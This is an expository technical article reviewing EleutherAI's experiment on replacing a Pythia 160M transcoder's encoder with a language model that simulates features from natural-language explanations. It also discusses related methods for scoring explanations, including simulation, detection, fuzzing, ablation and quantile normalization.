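# Partially rewriting a transformer in natural language: EleutherAI's test of explanation faithfulness

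## Feature explanations and how they were tested before

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, and in recent years they have had language models write the descriptions. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025), of the non-profit group EleutherAI, tested whether such descriptions are accurate enough to replace the parts they describe. They split one layer of a small language model into units called features. A second model used a one-sentence explanation of each feature to predict how active it should be, and the researchers put these predictions back into the first model. When they did this for every feature, the first model got worse at predicting text by about as much as when they deleted the layer's output.

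Interest in making networks readable comes from AI safety. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes "microscope AI", in which people train a predictive model, read off what it has learned and act on that knowledge themselves, so that the model never acts in the world. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) proposes "imitative generalization", which would search directly for something readable, such as a network with text annotations on its parts, that fits the data and that humans find plausible.

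### From neurons to features

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so lower is better. Inside a transformer, the usual architecture for such models, each token has a vector of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feedforward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they received:

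$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Deleting an MLP's output means adding zero at that step, and the rest of the model uses what is already in the stream.

An MLP contains many neurons, each of which produces one number per token, called its activation. Trying to understand a model by labeling its neurons one by one mostly fails, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active in unrelated contexts. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in an image classifier that is strongly active on snow and skiing and more weakly active on dog-like animals. A label based only on the images that activate this neuron most strongly will leave out the animals.

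Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on activation vectors from the model. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from the few that are not:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

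ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Each feature has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, a fixed vector that the decoder multiplies by the activation and adds to the output. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ while keeping few features active, either by penalizing activations or by keeping only the $k$ largest.

A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimize

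$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $\lambda$ sets how heavily activity counts against it. An SAE rebuilds a state of the model. A transcoder imitates what a feedforward layer does to its input, so it can take that layer's place. The change of target does not seem to make features harder to read: when Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, they saw a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

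In both kinds of network, the encoder only determines how active each feature is. A reader with a good enough description of every feature could in principle replace the encoder, and Paulo and Belrose based their test on this idea.

### How a feature gets its explanation

Features come without labels, and a single SAE can have millions of them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built EleutherAI's pipeline for writing explanations, released it in 2024, and described it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They run the model over ten million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they take 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it is active, mark the active tokens, list the activation strengths, and prompt Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for a short description of the pattern.

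In their prompt's worked example, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." At this level of detail, the pipeline costs about $200 per million features. Checking whether the explanations are good is harder than generating them.

### Simulation scores, and an audit of them

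The first widely used check came from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, from text excerpts on which each neuron was most active. To score an explanation, they gave it to GPT-4 with a new text and had GPT-4 simulate the neuron by predicting how active it would be at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

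Neurons are active so rarely that a handful of random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of random excerpts and those that activate the neuron most strongly. Even on this easier mix, neurons in the one layer the notes cite averaged only 0.147. But OpenAI also counted more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and took such a score to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

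In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) drew 300 neurons at random from that top group, the roughly 1,700 with scores of 0.8 or more, and tested each explanation in two directions. First they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active on it. Then they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covers them.

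Precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the strings an explanation covered left the neuron inactive. Recall was 0.50, so the explanations covered half of the strings that activated the neuron. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The explanations still did far better than random pairings of neurons and explanations, which scored zero on the combined measure. Within the audited group, however, explanations with higher simulation scores did not do better (the correlation was −0.1).

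How can an explanation score above 0.8 and be wrong this often? Huang and colleagues trace it to the sample. The simulation score rests on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half of what it covers. The five strong excerpts contain "2000" and will normally not expose the mistake, so one of the five random excerpts has to contain "2001". If a share $p$ of the corpus does, the chance of that is

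$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, the error shows up in about one of every 200 scorings, and the explanation can get a perfect score in the other 199. A correlation on ten texts therefore rarely detects false positives (cases where the explanation predicts activity and there is none) when the words that trigger them are rare, as most words in a large corpus are.

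### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI's researchers similarly complained in a July 2024 post that simulation scoring favours broad explanations. Their example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers every true case but also many false ones, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the cases after "won't". A simulator given the broad explanation could mark every "stop" as active and still reach a high correlation.

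Paulo and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts where the feature is active from texts where it is not. To compute a detection score, they give a language model the explanation and five snippets at a time, and the model has to pick out the snippets on which the feature is active. In their example, the explanation concerns American football positions, specifically the tight end. A snippet about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski counts as a match, but snippets about a defensive end or about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* do not.

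Fuzzing works on single tokens. The model sees snippets with some words marked and has to say whether the marks are right. For example, "tight end" is correctly marked in the Gronkowski snippet, but "about" and "men" are wrongly marked in a snippet about offensive line coaches, even though that snippet concerns football.

The two scores can differ widely for the same explanation. One feature was explained as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a note that the tone is often formal. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. It described the right kind of word but gave almost no help in predicting when the feature is active on such a word, which is most of what has to be predicted for a common verb like "is".

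Detection scores also depend on which snippets the explaining model sees, and no sampling rule suits every feature. For a feature active on "buffer" and related words, the snippets with the strongest activations led to an explanation about buffers alone, which scored 0.74. When the snippets came from the whole range of activations, the explanation also covered "buff" and the television series *Buffy*, and the score rose to 0.93. The same change lowered another feature's score from 0.89 to 0.54. Its strongest snippets had led to an explanation about food, often leftovers, but the mixed snippets led to a vague sentence about prepositions and articles.

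*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports average scores of 81% for detection and 86% for fuzzing on Pythia 160M, the model in the rewriting experiment, using a transcoder of the same design. Guessing would give about 50%, because half the test snippets are active. The even split is also the tests' weakness. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of ordinary text, so random inactive snippets seldom resemble the active ones. An explanation that mentions only "stop" will pass if no inactive snippet contains the word.

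### Ablation scoring

All of these scores compare an explanation with a record of activations. They leave open what a wrong prediction costs the model. Bills and colleagues had a second test that measures this, ablation scoring, and the rewriting experiment descends directly from it. They run the model on a text, replace one neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, let the run continue (a procedure known as patching), and compare the model's output with that of an untouched run. Then they do the same with the neuron held at its mean activation. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht, the score is

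$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on the text $x$, $n$ is the neuron, $s(x)$ is its simulated activations and $\mu$ is its mean activation over all tokens. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the positions in the text. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, 0 if they shift it as much as the constant $\mu$ does, and negative if they shift it more. If the constant shifts the output by 0.010 and the simulation shifts it by 0.008, the explanation has recovered a fifth of the neuron's effect.

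A simulator's predictions can all be ten times too large and still correlate perfectly with the real activations, but patching them into the model would wreck its output. Bills and colleagues therefore rescaled the predictions before patching them in.

Oikarinen and Weng report that most of the neuron explanations scored very close to 0 on random text, hardly better than the constant. Their own experiments on an image classifier, which used loss in place of the divergence, gave similar results. Their best method reached an average correlation of 0.38 and an ablation score of 0.07, compared with an ablation score of about 0.02 at most for earlier methods. Across methods, they found a quadratic relation between the two scores. This is roughly what one should expect, since a prediction with correlation $r$ accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance. An explanation with a fairly high correlation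 can therefore recover very little of what a neuron does.

Ablation scoring also takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation as a proxy. Ablation scoring also tests one neuron at a time, with every other neuron at its true value, so it doesn't measure how the errors of different explanations combine. Paulo and Belrose patched in predictions for all the features of a layer together and measured the loss, using an output of zero, rather than the mean, as the baseline.

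## Replacing a transcoder's encoder with a language model

Paulo and Belrose ran their test on Pythia 160M, a twelve-layer research model from EleutherAI, with a transcoder that imitates the MLP in its sixth layer. A second language model replaces the transcoder's encoder by rating how well each explanation fits a text. Much of the procedure consists of converting these ratings into activations that the decoder can use.

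### The transcoder

The transcoder computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, a vector of 768 numbers. $W_1$ and $b_1$ form the encoder, which calculates one number for each of 32,768 features. TopK keeps the 32 largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. $W_2$ is the decoder, with one column per feature, so the first term is a weighted sum of 32 columns. $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ is a skip connection, which multiplies the input by a single matrix and adds the result to the output, bypassing the features. $b_2$ is a constant vector.

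In the standard layer described earlier, attention adds its output to a vector, and the MLP then processes the result. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that in Pythia models, attention and the MLP instead process the same vector in parallel, and the layer adds both outputs to that vector.

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}) + \text{MLP}(x)$$

The transcoder's features therefore depend only on what the first five layers have computed. Attention in the sixth layer has no effect on them.

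TopK replaces the penalty on activity that Dunefsky and colleagues used. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it for SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). With a penalty, researchers have to try values of $\lambda$ until about the right number of features is active. The penalty also pushes every positive activation toward zero, including those that should be large. With TopK, researchers choose the number directly and train on the squared error alone. The number matters for the rewriting experiment because it fixes how often an average feature is active, which is on 32 of every 32,768 tokens, or about 0.1%.

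The skip connection makes up for a weakness of having so few active features. Take a token on which some set $S$ of 32 features is active. As long as small changes to $x$ leave this set the same, the first term equals

$$W_{2,S}\,(W_{1,S}\,x + b_{1,S})$$

where the subscript keeps only the columns and rows that belong to $S$. The matrix $W_{2,S}W_{1,S}$ has rank 32 at most. The input can change in 768 independent directions, and in at least 736 of them a small change has no effect on this term. A real MLP responds to many more directions. $W_{\text{skip}}$ can handle the part of that response that is the same on every token, and the features are then free to represent what varies.

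In their comparison of transcoders and SAEs, Paulo and colleagues measured how much the skip connection helps. They replaced an MLP in Pythia 160M with transcoders that had 32,768 features, 32 of them active. The model's loss rose by 1.23% without the skip connection and by 0.73% with it. Detection and fuzzing scores were also one or two points higher with the skip connection.

Training used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. Each step used 64 sequences of 2,049 tokens, for a total of about 61,000 steps. $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ started at zero and $b_2$ at the average output of the MLP, so the transcoder initially gave the same output for every token. The transcoder is much larger than the MLP it imitates, with about 25 million entries in each of $W_1$ and $W_2$, compared with fewer than 5 million weights in the entire MLP.

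Nobody has described $W_{\text{skip}}$ in natural language. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple one-directional parts, might make it interpretable, but they leave this for later work. Replacing the encoder leaves the skip connection unchanged, so even when a language model simulates all 32,768 features, part of the layer's output still comes from an unexplained matrix.

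Paulo and Belrose repeated the experiment with an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer. This SAE has no skip term. An SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, so with a skip term, training could set $W_{\text{skip}}$ to the identity matrix and get a perfect score without any features. The SAE also replaces the model's whole state at that token, including everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream, whereas a bad imitation of the MLP leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

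### From explanation to rating

Llama 3.1 70B writes the explanations, using the EleutherAI pipeline. For each feature, it is given 40 snippets, four from each tenth of the feature's activation range, because the simulator must also recognize weak activity. The pipeline searches ten million tokens, and an average feature is active on nearly 10,000 of them, so there are many examples to choose from.

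Paulo and colleagues instruct the explaining model to be concise and not to list several possible interpretations. A feature that is active in two unrelated contexts therefore still gets one description, which has to be either broad enough for both or wrong about one of them. They also tried letting the model reason step by step, but this took much more time without noticeably raising the scores, so they left it out of their main experiments. The method cannot capture patterns that depend on more than 32 tokens of context, because the explaining model never receives more than that at once.

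The simulator is a smaller model, Llama 3 Instruct 8B. For each feature and each text, it receives the explanation and the text with the last token marked, and rates how strongly that token represents the feature. Paulo and Belrose tell it in the prompt that most tokens will be unrelated to the explanation, that low ratings should be more common than high ones, and that the top rating is only for exact matches. The prompt can also include a score between 0 and 1 alongside an explanation, so that the simulator can be more confident about good explanations.

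They do not take the rating that the simulator would print. They read off the probability that it gives to each possible rating $r$ and compute the mean:

$$p = \sum_{r=0}^{9} r \cdot P(r)$$

Suppose the explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment" and the text ends in "over the moon". If the simulator assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, the prediction is 8.3. For a text that ends in "dishwasher", it might assign 0.95 to a rating of 0, 0.04 to 1 and 0.01 to 2, which makes the prediction 0.06.

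Paulo and Belrose give the scale as 0 to 10 in their main text but as 0 to 9 in the prompt they print. The prompt is probably right, since 0 to 9 matches the ten possible ratings and EleutherAI used the same scale in a companion study on Gemma 2 9B, a larger model from Google. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because the next step uses only the order of the predictions.

The task is harder than the detection test, in which half of the snippets activate the feature. Here the simulator has to judge a single token, and the average feature is inactive on about 999 of every 1,000 tokens.

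### From rating to activation

Feeding the predictions straight into the decoder would have made its output badly wrong. A prediction of 8.3 rates how well the explanation fits, but the decoder would use it to multiply a column of $W_2$, and the typical size of that multiplier differs from feature to feature. The predictions are also almost never exactly zero. The "dishwasher" text still gets 0.06, and the decoder would add up thousands of such small amounts.

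Keeping only the 32 highest ratings would remove the small amounts, but it would favour features with vague explanations. A simulator could reasonably give the pipeline's vague explanation about prepositions and articles a high rating on every "of" and "the", even if the feature is rarely active. A few dozen explanations like this would fill all 32 places in much ordinary English text.

Paulo and Belrose deal with both problems through quantile normalization, which they apply to each feature separately:

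$$a = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(p)\big)$$

$F_{\text{pred}}(p)$ is the share of this feature's predictions that are no higher than $p$. $F_{\text{true}}^{-1}(q)$ is the activation that a share $q$ of the feature's true activations do not exceed. They therefore replace each prediction with the true activation at the same percentile. The predictions come from 10,000 texts and the true activations from ten million tokens.

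Take a feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens. In the sample of ten million it has 10,000 non-zero activations and 9,990,000 zeros. With invented values for the predictions and activations, the conversion looks like this:

| Rank among 10,000 predictions | Prediction $p$ | $F_{\text{pred}}(p)$ | Matching place among the 10,000 non-zero activations | Activation $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 5.8 | 0.9998 | about 2,000th highest | 4.1 |
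| 7th | 3.9 | 0.9994 | about 6,000th highest | 1.7 |
| 10th | 3.1 | 0.9991 | about 9,000th highest | 0.6 |
| 11th | 3.0 | 0.9990 | none | 0 |
| 500th | 0.6 | 0.9501 | none | 0 |

Only the ten highest predictions activate the feature. The tenth and eleventh differ by 0.1 on the rating scale, but only the tenth activates it. The mean rating is therefore more useful than the single most likely rating, which is a whole number from 0 to 9. Thousands of texts would tie on whole numbers, making it impossible to tell which ten rank highest.

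The vague explanation about prepositions can no longer dominate the list, since its feature gets non-zero values exactly as often as it should. The normalization corrects how often and how strongly a feature is active, but it never changes the order of the predictions. If the simulator rates a text where the feature is inactive above one where it is active, the first text will also get the higher activation.

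This step also gives the explanations some help. It uses measurements from ten million tokens of how often each feature is active and how strong its activity tends to be, so the sentence describing the feature doesn't have to include that information. A person who had only the 32,768 sentences and a new text could not do this step.

### Why 10,000 texts are few

An average feature has only ten non-zero values, which is little data, and rarer features have even less. For a feature active on one token in 100,000, the expected number of active texts in the sample is 0.1.

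The trouble is that the normalization imposes a long-run frequency on a small sample. Consider 1,000 texts instead of 10,000. An average feature then gets one non-zero value, which goes to whichever text has the highest prediction. If the texts are independent draws, the number on which the feature truly is active roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1:

$$P(\text{no active text}) \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37, \qquad P(\text{two or more}) \approx 1 - 2e^{-1} \approx 0.26$$

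So for more than a third of such features, the sample contains no true activation and the procedure has to create a false one. For another quarter, it has to miss at least one true activation. These errors would occur even if the explanations and the simulator were perfect. With 10,000 texts, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation about 3, so the forced errors are a smaller share of the total, though they don't disappear.

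As this predicts, Paulo and Belrose found that with 1,000 texts, the normalized values differed more from the true activations on those texts, and the patched model did much worse. They then took the target distribution from the true activations on the test texts themselves. With this change, a feature active on three of the texts gets three non-zero values, and a feature active on none stays off. The loss improved at both sample sizes.

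That variant helps locate the problem, but it gives the simulator information about the texts it is tested on. If a feature is inactive on all of them, this information removes every false positive for that feature, whatever its explanation. Paulo and Belrose expect the two versions to converge with more texts, but they say they did not have the resources to use 100,000.

### Patching in all the features, or some of them

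After normalization, each text has a list of 32,768 values, most of them zero. Paulo and Belrose keep the 32 largest, as TopK would have done, multiply them by the decoder's columns, and replace the MLP's output with the result. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and they compute the loss from its next-token prediction. A large false positive adds a wrong column and, because only 32 values are kept, can also push out a correct one.

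The simulator rates only the last token of a text, so the patch can replace features only at that position. Attention in the later layers still receives intact vectors from all the earlier tokens. Using simulated features at every position would damage those vectors too, so this test is milder than a full replacement of the layer.

Simulating everything at once gives a single result, and it could fail for many reasons. Paulo and Belrose therefore also rewrote the layer partially. They choose a set $R$ of features to simulate and take the true activations for all others:

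$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if feature } i \text{ is in } R \\ \text{the encoder's value} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When $R$ is empty, this is the ordinary transcoder. As $R$ grows, the loss shows how many features can be simulated before the model degrades too far. $R$ contains either the features whose explanations have the highest detection scores, calculated on 100 active and 100 inactive snippets, or features drawn at random. If explanations with higher scores tend to be better substitutes for their features, the model should do better with the high-scoring set than with a random set of the same size.

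Equal shares of the features can account for different shares of the layer's activity. A random tenth of the features includes, on average, 3.2 of the 32 that are active on a token. The best-explained tenth may include more or fewer, depending on how often its features are active. If well-explained features tend to be active less often, part of their advantage comes from replacing less of the layer's activity.

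### The cost

Every value in the list needs its own prediction, which makes

$$32{,}768 \times 10{,}000 = 327{,}680{,}000$$

runs of the simulator for one layer of a very small model. All of this yields just 10,000 measurements of the loss, because each text contributes a single next-token prediction. A server that handled 1,000 prompts per second would need almost four days.

Writing the explanations costs far less than judging texts with them. At the pipeline's rate of 200 dollars per million features, explaining the whole transcoder costs less than 7 dollars. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scoring with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs 588 dollars per 100,000 features, with 100 texts each. That is ten million judgments, so at that rate 327 million would cost about 19,000 dollars. The actual cost was probably different, because the simulator was a much smaller model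 and each prompt covered one token instead of five snippets.

Earlier simulation tests could save work by testing only a few hundred features, or by getting ratings for all the tokens of a text in one pass. Paulo and colleagues estimated that the one-pass method costs about a fifth as much as going token by token. A full rewriting can't be limited to a few hundred features, because the decoder needs a value for every feature before it can produce any output. In the companion study, where the SAE had 131,000 features, EleutherAI avoided most of the work by showing the simulator only the features that were active on a text and 1,000 random inactive ones. But this leaves out most of the inactive features, any of which the simulator could wrongly mark as active, and a full rewriting has to include them all.

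## How much the rewritten model lost

The unmodified Pythia 160M had a loss of 3.19 ± 0.09 nats on the test texts, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 4% for the correct next token. Paulo and Belrose describe the damage from each replacement by identifying the point in Pythia's training when it predicted text equally badly.

| What replaces the component in layer six | Equivalent point in Pythia's training | Training tokens by then |
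|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | the end | 300 billion |
| Transcoder with true activations | about 25% | 75 billion |
| SAE with true activations | about 10% | 30 billion |
| Transcoder with all features simulated | 10–15% | 30–45 billion |
| The same, without normalization | barely trained | close to none |

Much of the damage occurs before any explanation is used. The transcoder alone takes the model back to the 25% mark, and the SAE alone does about as much damage as the transcoder with every feature simulated. The last row shows how much the results depend on quantile normalization, which gives each feature its true frequency and range of activation. Without it, high values are orders of magnitude more common in the predictions than in the true activations, and simulating even a fifth of the features ruined the model's performance.

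### Training checkpoints as a yardstick

A rise in loss is hard to judge by its size alone. Earlier researchers often reported the share of the loss that a replacement recovers relative to setting the component to zero. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that nearly any replacement scores well by comparison. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, yet the patched model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

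The same comparison is easy to make for Pythia because EleutherAI published 144 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved during training. According to *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), training covered about 300 billion tokens, with 2,097,152 in every step, so any fraction of the data used the same fraction of the compute.

For a model this small, however, comparison with training checkpoints is an imprecise measure. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters get worse late in training, even on text from their own training corpus. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) puts the lowest training loss of Pythia 160M at step 76,409 out of 143,000. The finished model is therefore no better than some checkpoint from the first half of its training,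 so "25%" exaggerates how much the rewritten model lost. The learning rate schedule biases the comparison in the opposite direction. The learning rate falls gradually until the end of training, and intermediate checkpoints have missed part of that decline, so a model given a complete training run on a quarter of the data would probably beat the 25% checkpoint.

The differences in loss may also be tiny. Paulo and colleagues measured a 0.73% rise in loss for a skip transcoder of the same size, which would be 0.02 nats on a loss of 3.19. If the transcoder raised the loss by a similar amount here, the last three quarters of training lowered Pythia 160M's loss by about 0.02 nats. Paulo and Belrose note that they cannot give more precise equivalents because the checkpoints' loss on their texts does not fall steadily.

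### The comparison with zero

The rewritten model did about as well as a model with the layer's output set to zero. Paulo and Belrose describe this result in three ways. In the abstract, which EleutherAI's *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* repeats, the increase in loss is "statistically similar" to that from zeroing. In the introduction it is "only slightly smaller", and in the conclusion they are "still unable to outperform" the zero baseline. These descriptions are all consistent with a small advantage for the simulated features that lies within the error bars. Since both versions of the model ran on the same texts, a test on the per-text differences could have shown whether the advantage is real, but they don't report one. In a later paper on scoring features directly, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe the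 rewriting experiment as having had "mostly negative results".

Partial rewriting also showed no clear improvement over zeroing. When EleutherAI simulated only the features with the highest detection scores, the model did about as well as with zeroing, whatever the share of features. When the features were chosen at random, it did worse than with zeroing. Detection scores are therefore somewhat useful for predicting which features a simulator can replace, though part of the gap could come from how often the chosen features are active. The two selection methods give the same result when all 32,768 features are simulated, because both then include every feature.

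The rewritten model did beat the zero baseline in the variant that took its target distribution from the test texts. A real replacement could not use that distribution, because measuring how often a feature is active on new text requires the encoder that the explanations are supposed to replace. With a single test text, the method would map each feature's one prediction to its one true activation, giving a perfect result even if every explanation were nonsense.

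Paulo and Belrose expect, though they say they cannot be sure, that with 100,000 texts the standard version would catch up with this variant and also beat zeroing. For an average feature, the typical mismatch between its long-run frequency and its frequency in the sample would fall from about a third to a tenth. But the variant's unfair advantage also shrinks as the sample grows, so its loss may rise. The two versions' results would then converge somewhere between their present values, which lie on either side of the zero baseline or close to it.

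### What "zero" means with a skip connection

It is also unclear what exactly the rewritten layer tied with. If every feature is inactive, the transcoder's equation reduces to

$$f(x) = W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

With every feature inactive, the transcoder still outputs a constant, which started training as the MLP's average output, plus a linear correction learned alongside the features. Paulo and Belrose nevertheless treat this the same as an output of zero. They describe replacing the entire MLP with the zero vector, but also conclude that a predictor that always calls every feature inactive would do only slightly worse than their simulator. The caption of their main figure describes the baseline as "zeroing out a part of the transcoder", which could mean either.

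The meaning of the tie depends on what they did with the skip connection:

- If they kept it in the rewritten layer and compared with an MLP output of zero, the explanations get credit for work done by an unexplained matrix. The simulated features probably did harm, since the skip connection and the constant alone should do better than nothing. The explanations then look better than they are.
- If they kept it in both, the comparison isolates the features, and the tie means that simulating them was about as good as leaving them all off.
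- If they dropped it from the rewritten layer, some of the damage has nothing to do with explanations, because the decoder learned its columns on the assumption that the skip connection would do its share. The explanations then look worse than they are.

Paulo and Belrose do not say in the paper which of these they ran. It should be clear from the code, which they list as available on a branch of EleutherAI's pipeline.

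The SAE has no skip connection, but its zero baseline is far easier to beat. Setting the residual stream to zero at the last token erases everything the first six layers computed there, including which token it is. Later layers can only recover information from earlier positions, which the patch doesn't change. Paulo and Belrose call the SAE results similar to the transcoder's. If the simulated SAE features did no better than this baseline, that is a worse failure than doing no better than a model with the MLP removed.

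### How an informative explanation can tie with zero

It would be natural to conclude from a tie with zero that the explanations carry no information about the features. This doesn't follow, because normalization makes the zero baseline surprisingly hard to beat. Let $a$ be a feature's true activation, $\hat a$ the normalized prediction and $r$ their correlation. Normalization gives $a$ and $\hat a$ the same distribution, so the expected squared error is

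$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\hat a)^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[a^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[a\hat a] \approx 2(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$$

The approximation works because the mean activation of such a rarely active feature is close to zero compared with its spread. Always predicting zero gives an error of $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, so simulation is better only if $r$ is above 0.5. Below that, a confident wrong guess adds more error than predicting zero, since the decoder adds a column that should be absent as well as leaving out the one that belongs there.

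Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier experiment of the same kind on GPT-2 small. Their explanations were short token patterns with wildcards instead of English sentences. They simulated each feature from its patterns and multiplied the simulated value $s$ by $\mathbb{E}[sa]/\mathbb{E}[s^2]$, estimated on separate training tokens. This factor minimizes the squared error and shrinks unreliable predictions toward zero. The remaining error is $(1-r^2)\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, which cannot exceed that of the zero baseline. With the error of the zero baseline set to 1, the two methods compare as follows:

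| Correlation $r$ | Error with normalization | Error with shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Gao and colleagues found that their patterns captured more of GPT-2 small than bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) alone, which are a harder baseline to beat than zero.

Loss does not follow squared error exactly, and keeping only the 32 largest values changes the predictions again, so 0.5 is only a rough threshold. Still, the same ratings might have beaten the zero baseline if Paulo and Belrose had shrunk them. In this respect, their design makes the explanations look worse than they are. But the shrinkage factor comes from comparing predictions with true activations, so shrinking adds measured information that no explanation contains.

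### Explanations or simulator

Paulo and Belrose report no control with shuffled explanations, in which each feature would get the explanation of some other feature and everything else, including the normalization, would stay the same. The correlation would drop to about zero and, by the formula above, the squared error would be twice that of the zero baseline. Any increase in the model's loss would then measure how much the correct explanations contribute. Huang and colleagues included random pairings in their audit of neuron explanations.

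Their design also can't distinguish a bad explanation from a good one that the simulator misapplied. Llama 3 Instruct 8B is a small model, and it had to judge a single token without any examples of the feature's activity. A more capable simulator might do better with the same explanations, so this too could make them look worse than they are. Size alone probably matters little. In EleutherAI's companion study on Gemma 2 9B, a 70-billion-parameter simulator found 44% of the active features and an 8-billion-parameter one found 42%. Telling the smaller simulator how well each explanation had scored raised its share to about 58%, which suggests that it had been using the explanations poorly.

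### Medians, sample sizes and a single layer

For each text, Paulo and Belrose take the absolute difference between the patched model's loss and the original's. Each bar in the main figure shows the median of these differences, not the average increase in loss. They chose the median because a few texts have extreme values. Suppose the patch changes the loss on five texts by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 6.0 nats. The average increase is 1.22, but the median absolute difference is 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if the last value were 2.0 or 20.

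Taking absolute values makes every replacement look worse, because texts on which the patched model happens to do better also count as damage. The median hides the worst failures, which could favour simulation over zeroing. Zeroing only removes what the layer would have added, while a simulator can also insert a strong feature unrelated to the text. If such errors are rare but severe, simulation could match zeroing on the median but do clearly worse on the mean.

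The checkpoint equivalents raise the same issue. A checkpoint from the middle of training may have a lower average loss than the finished model, yet differ from it on nearly every text, with a higher loss on some and a lower loss on others. The median absolute difference would then be well above zero. Paulo and Belrose do not state whether they matched checkpoints by average loss or by this median.

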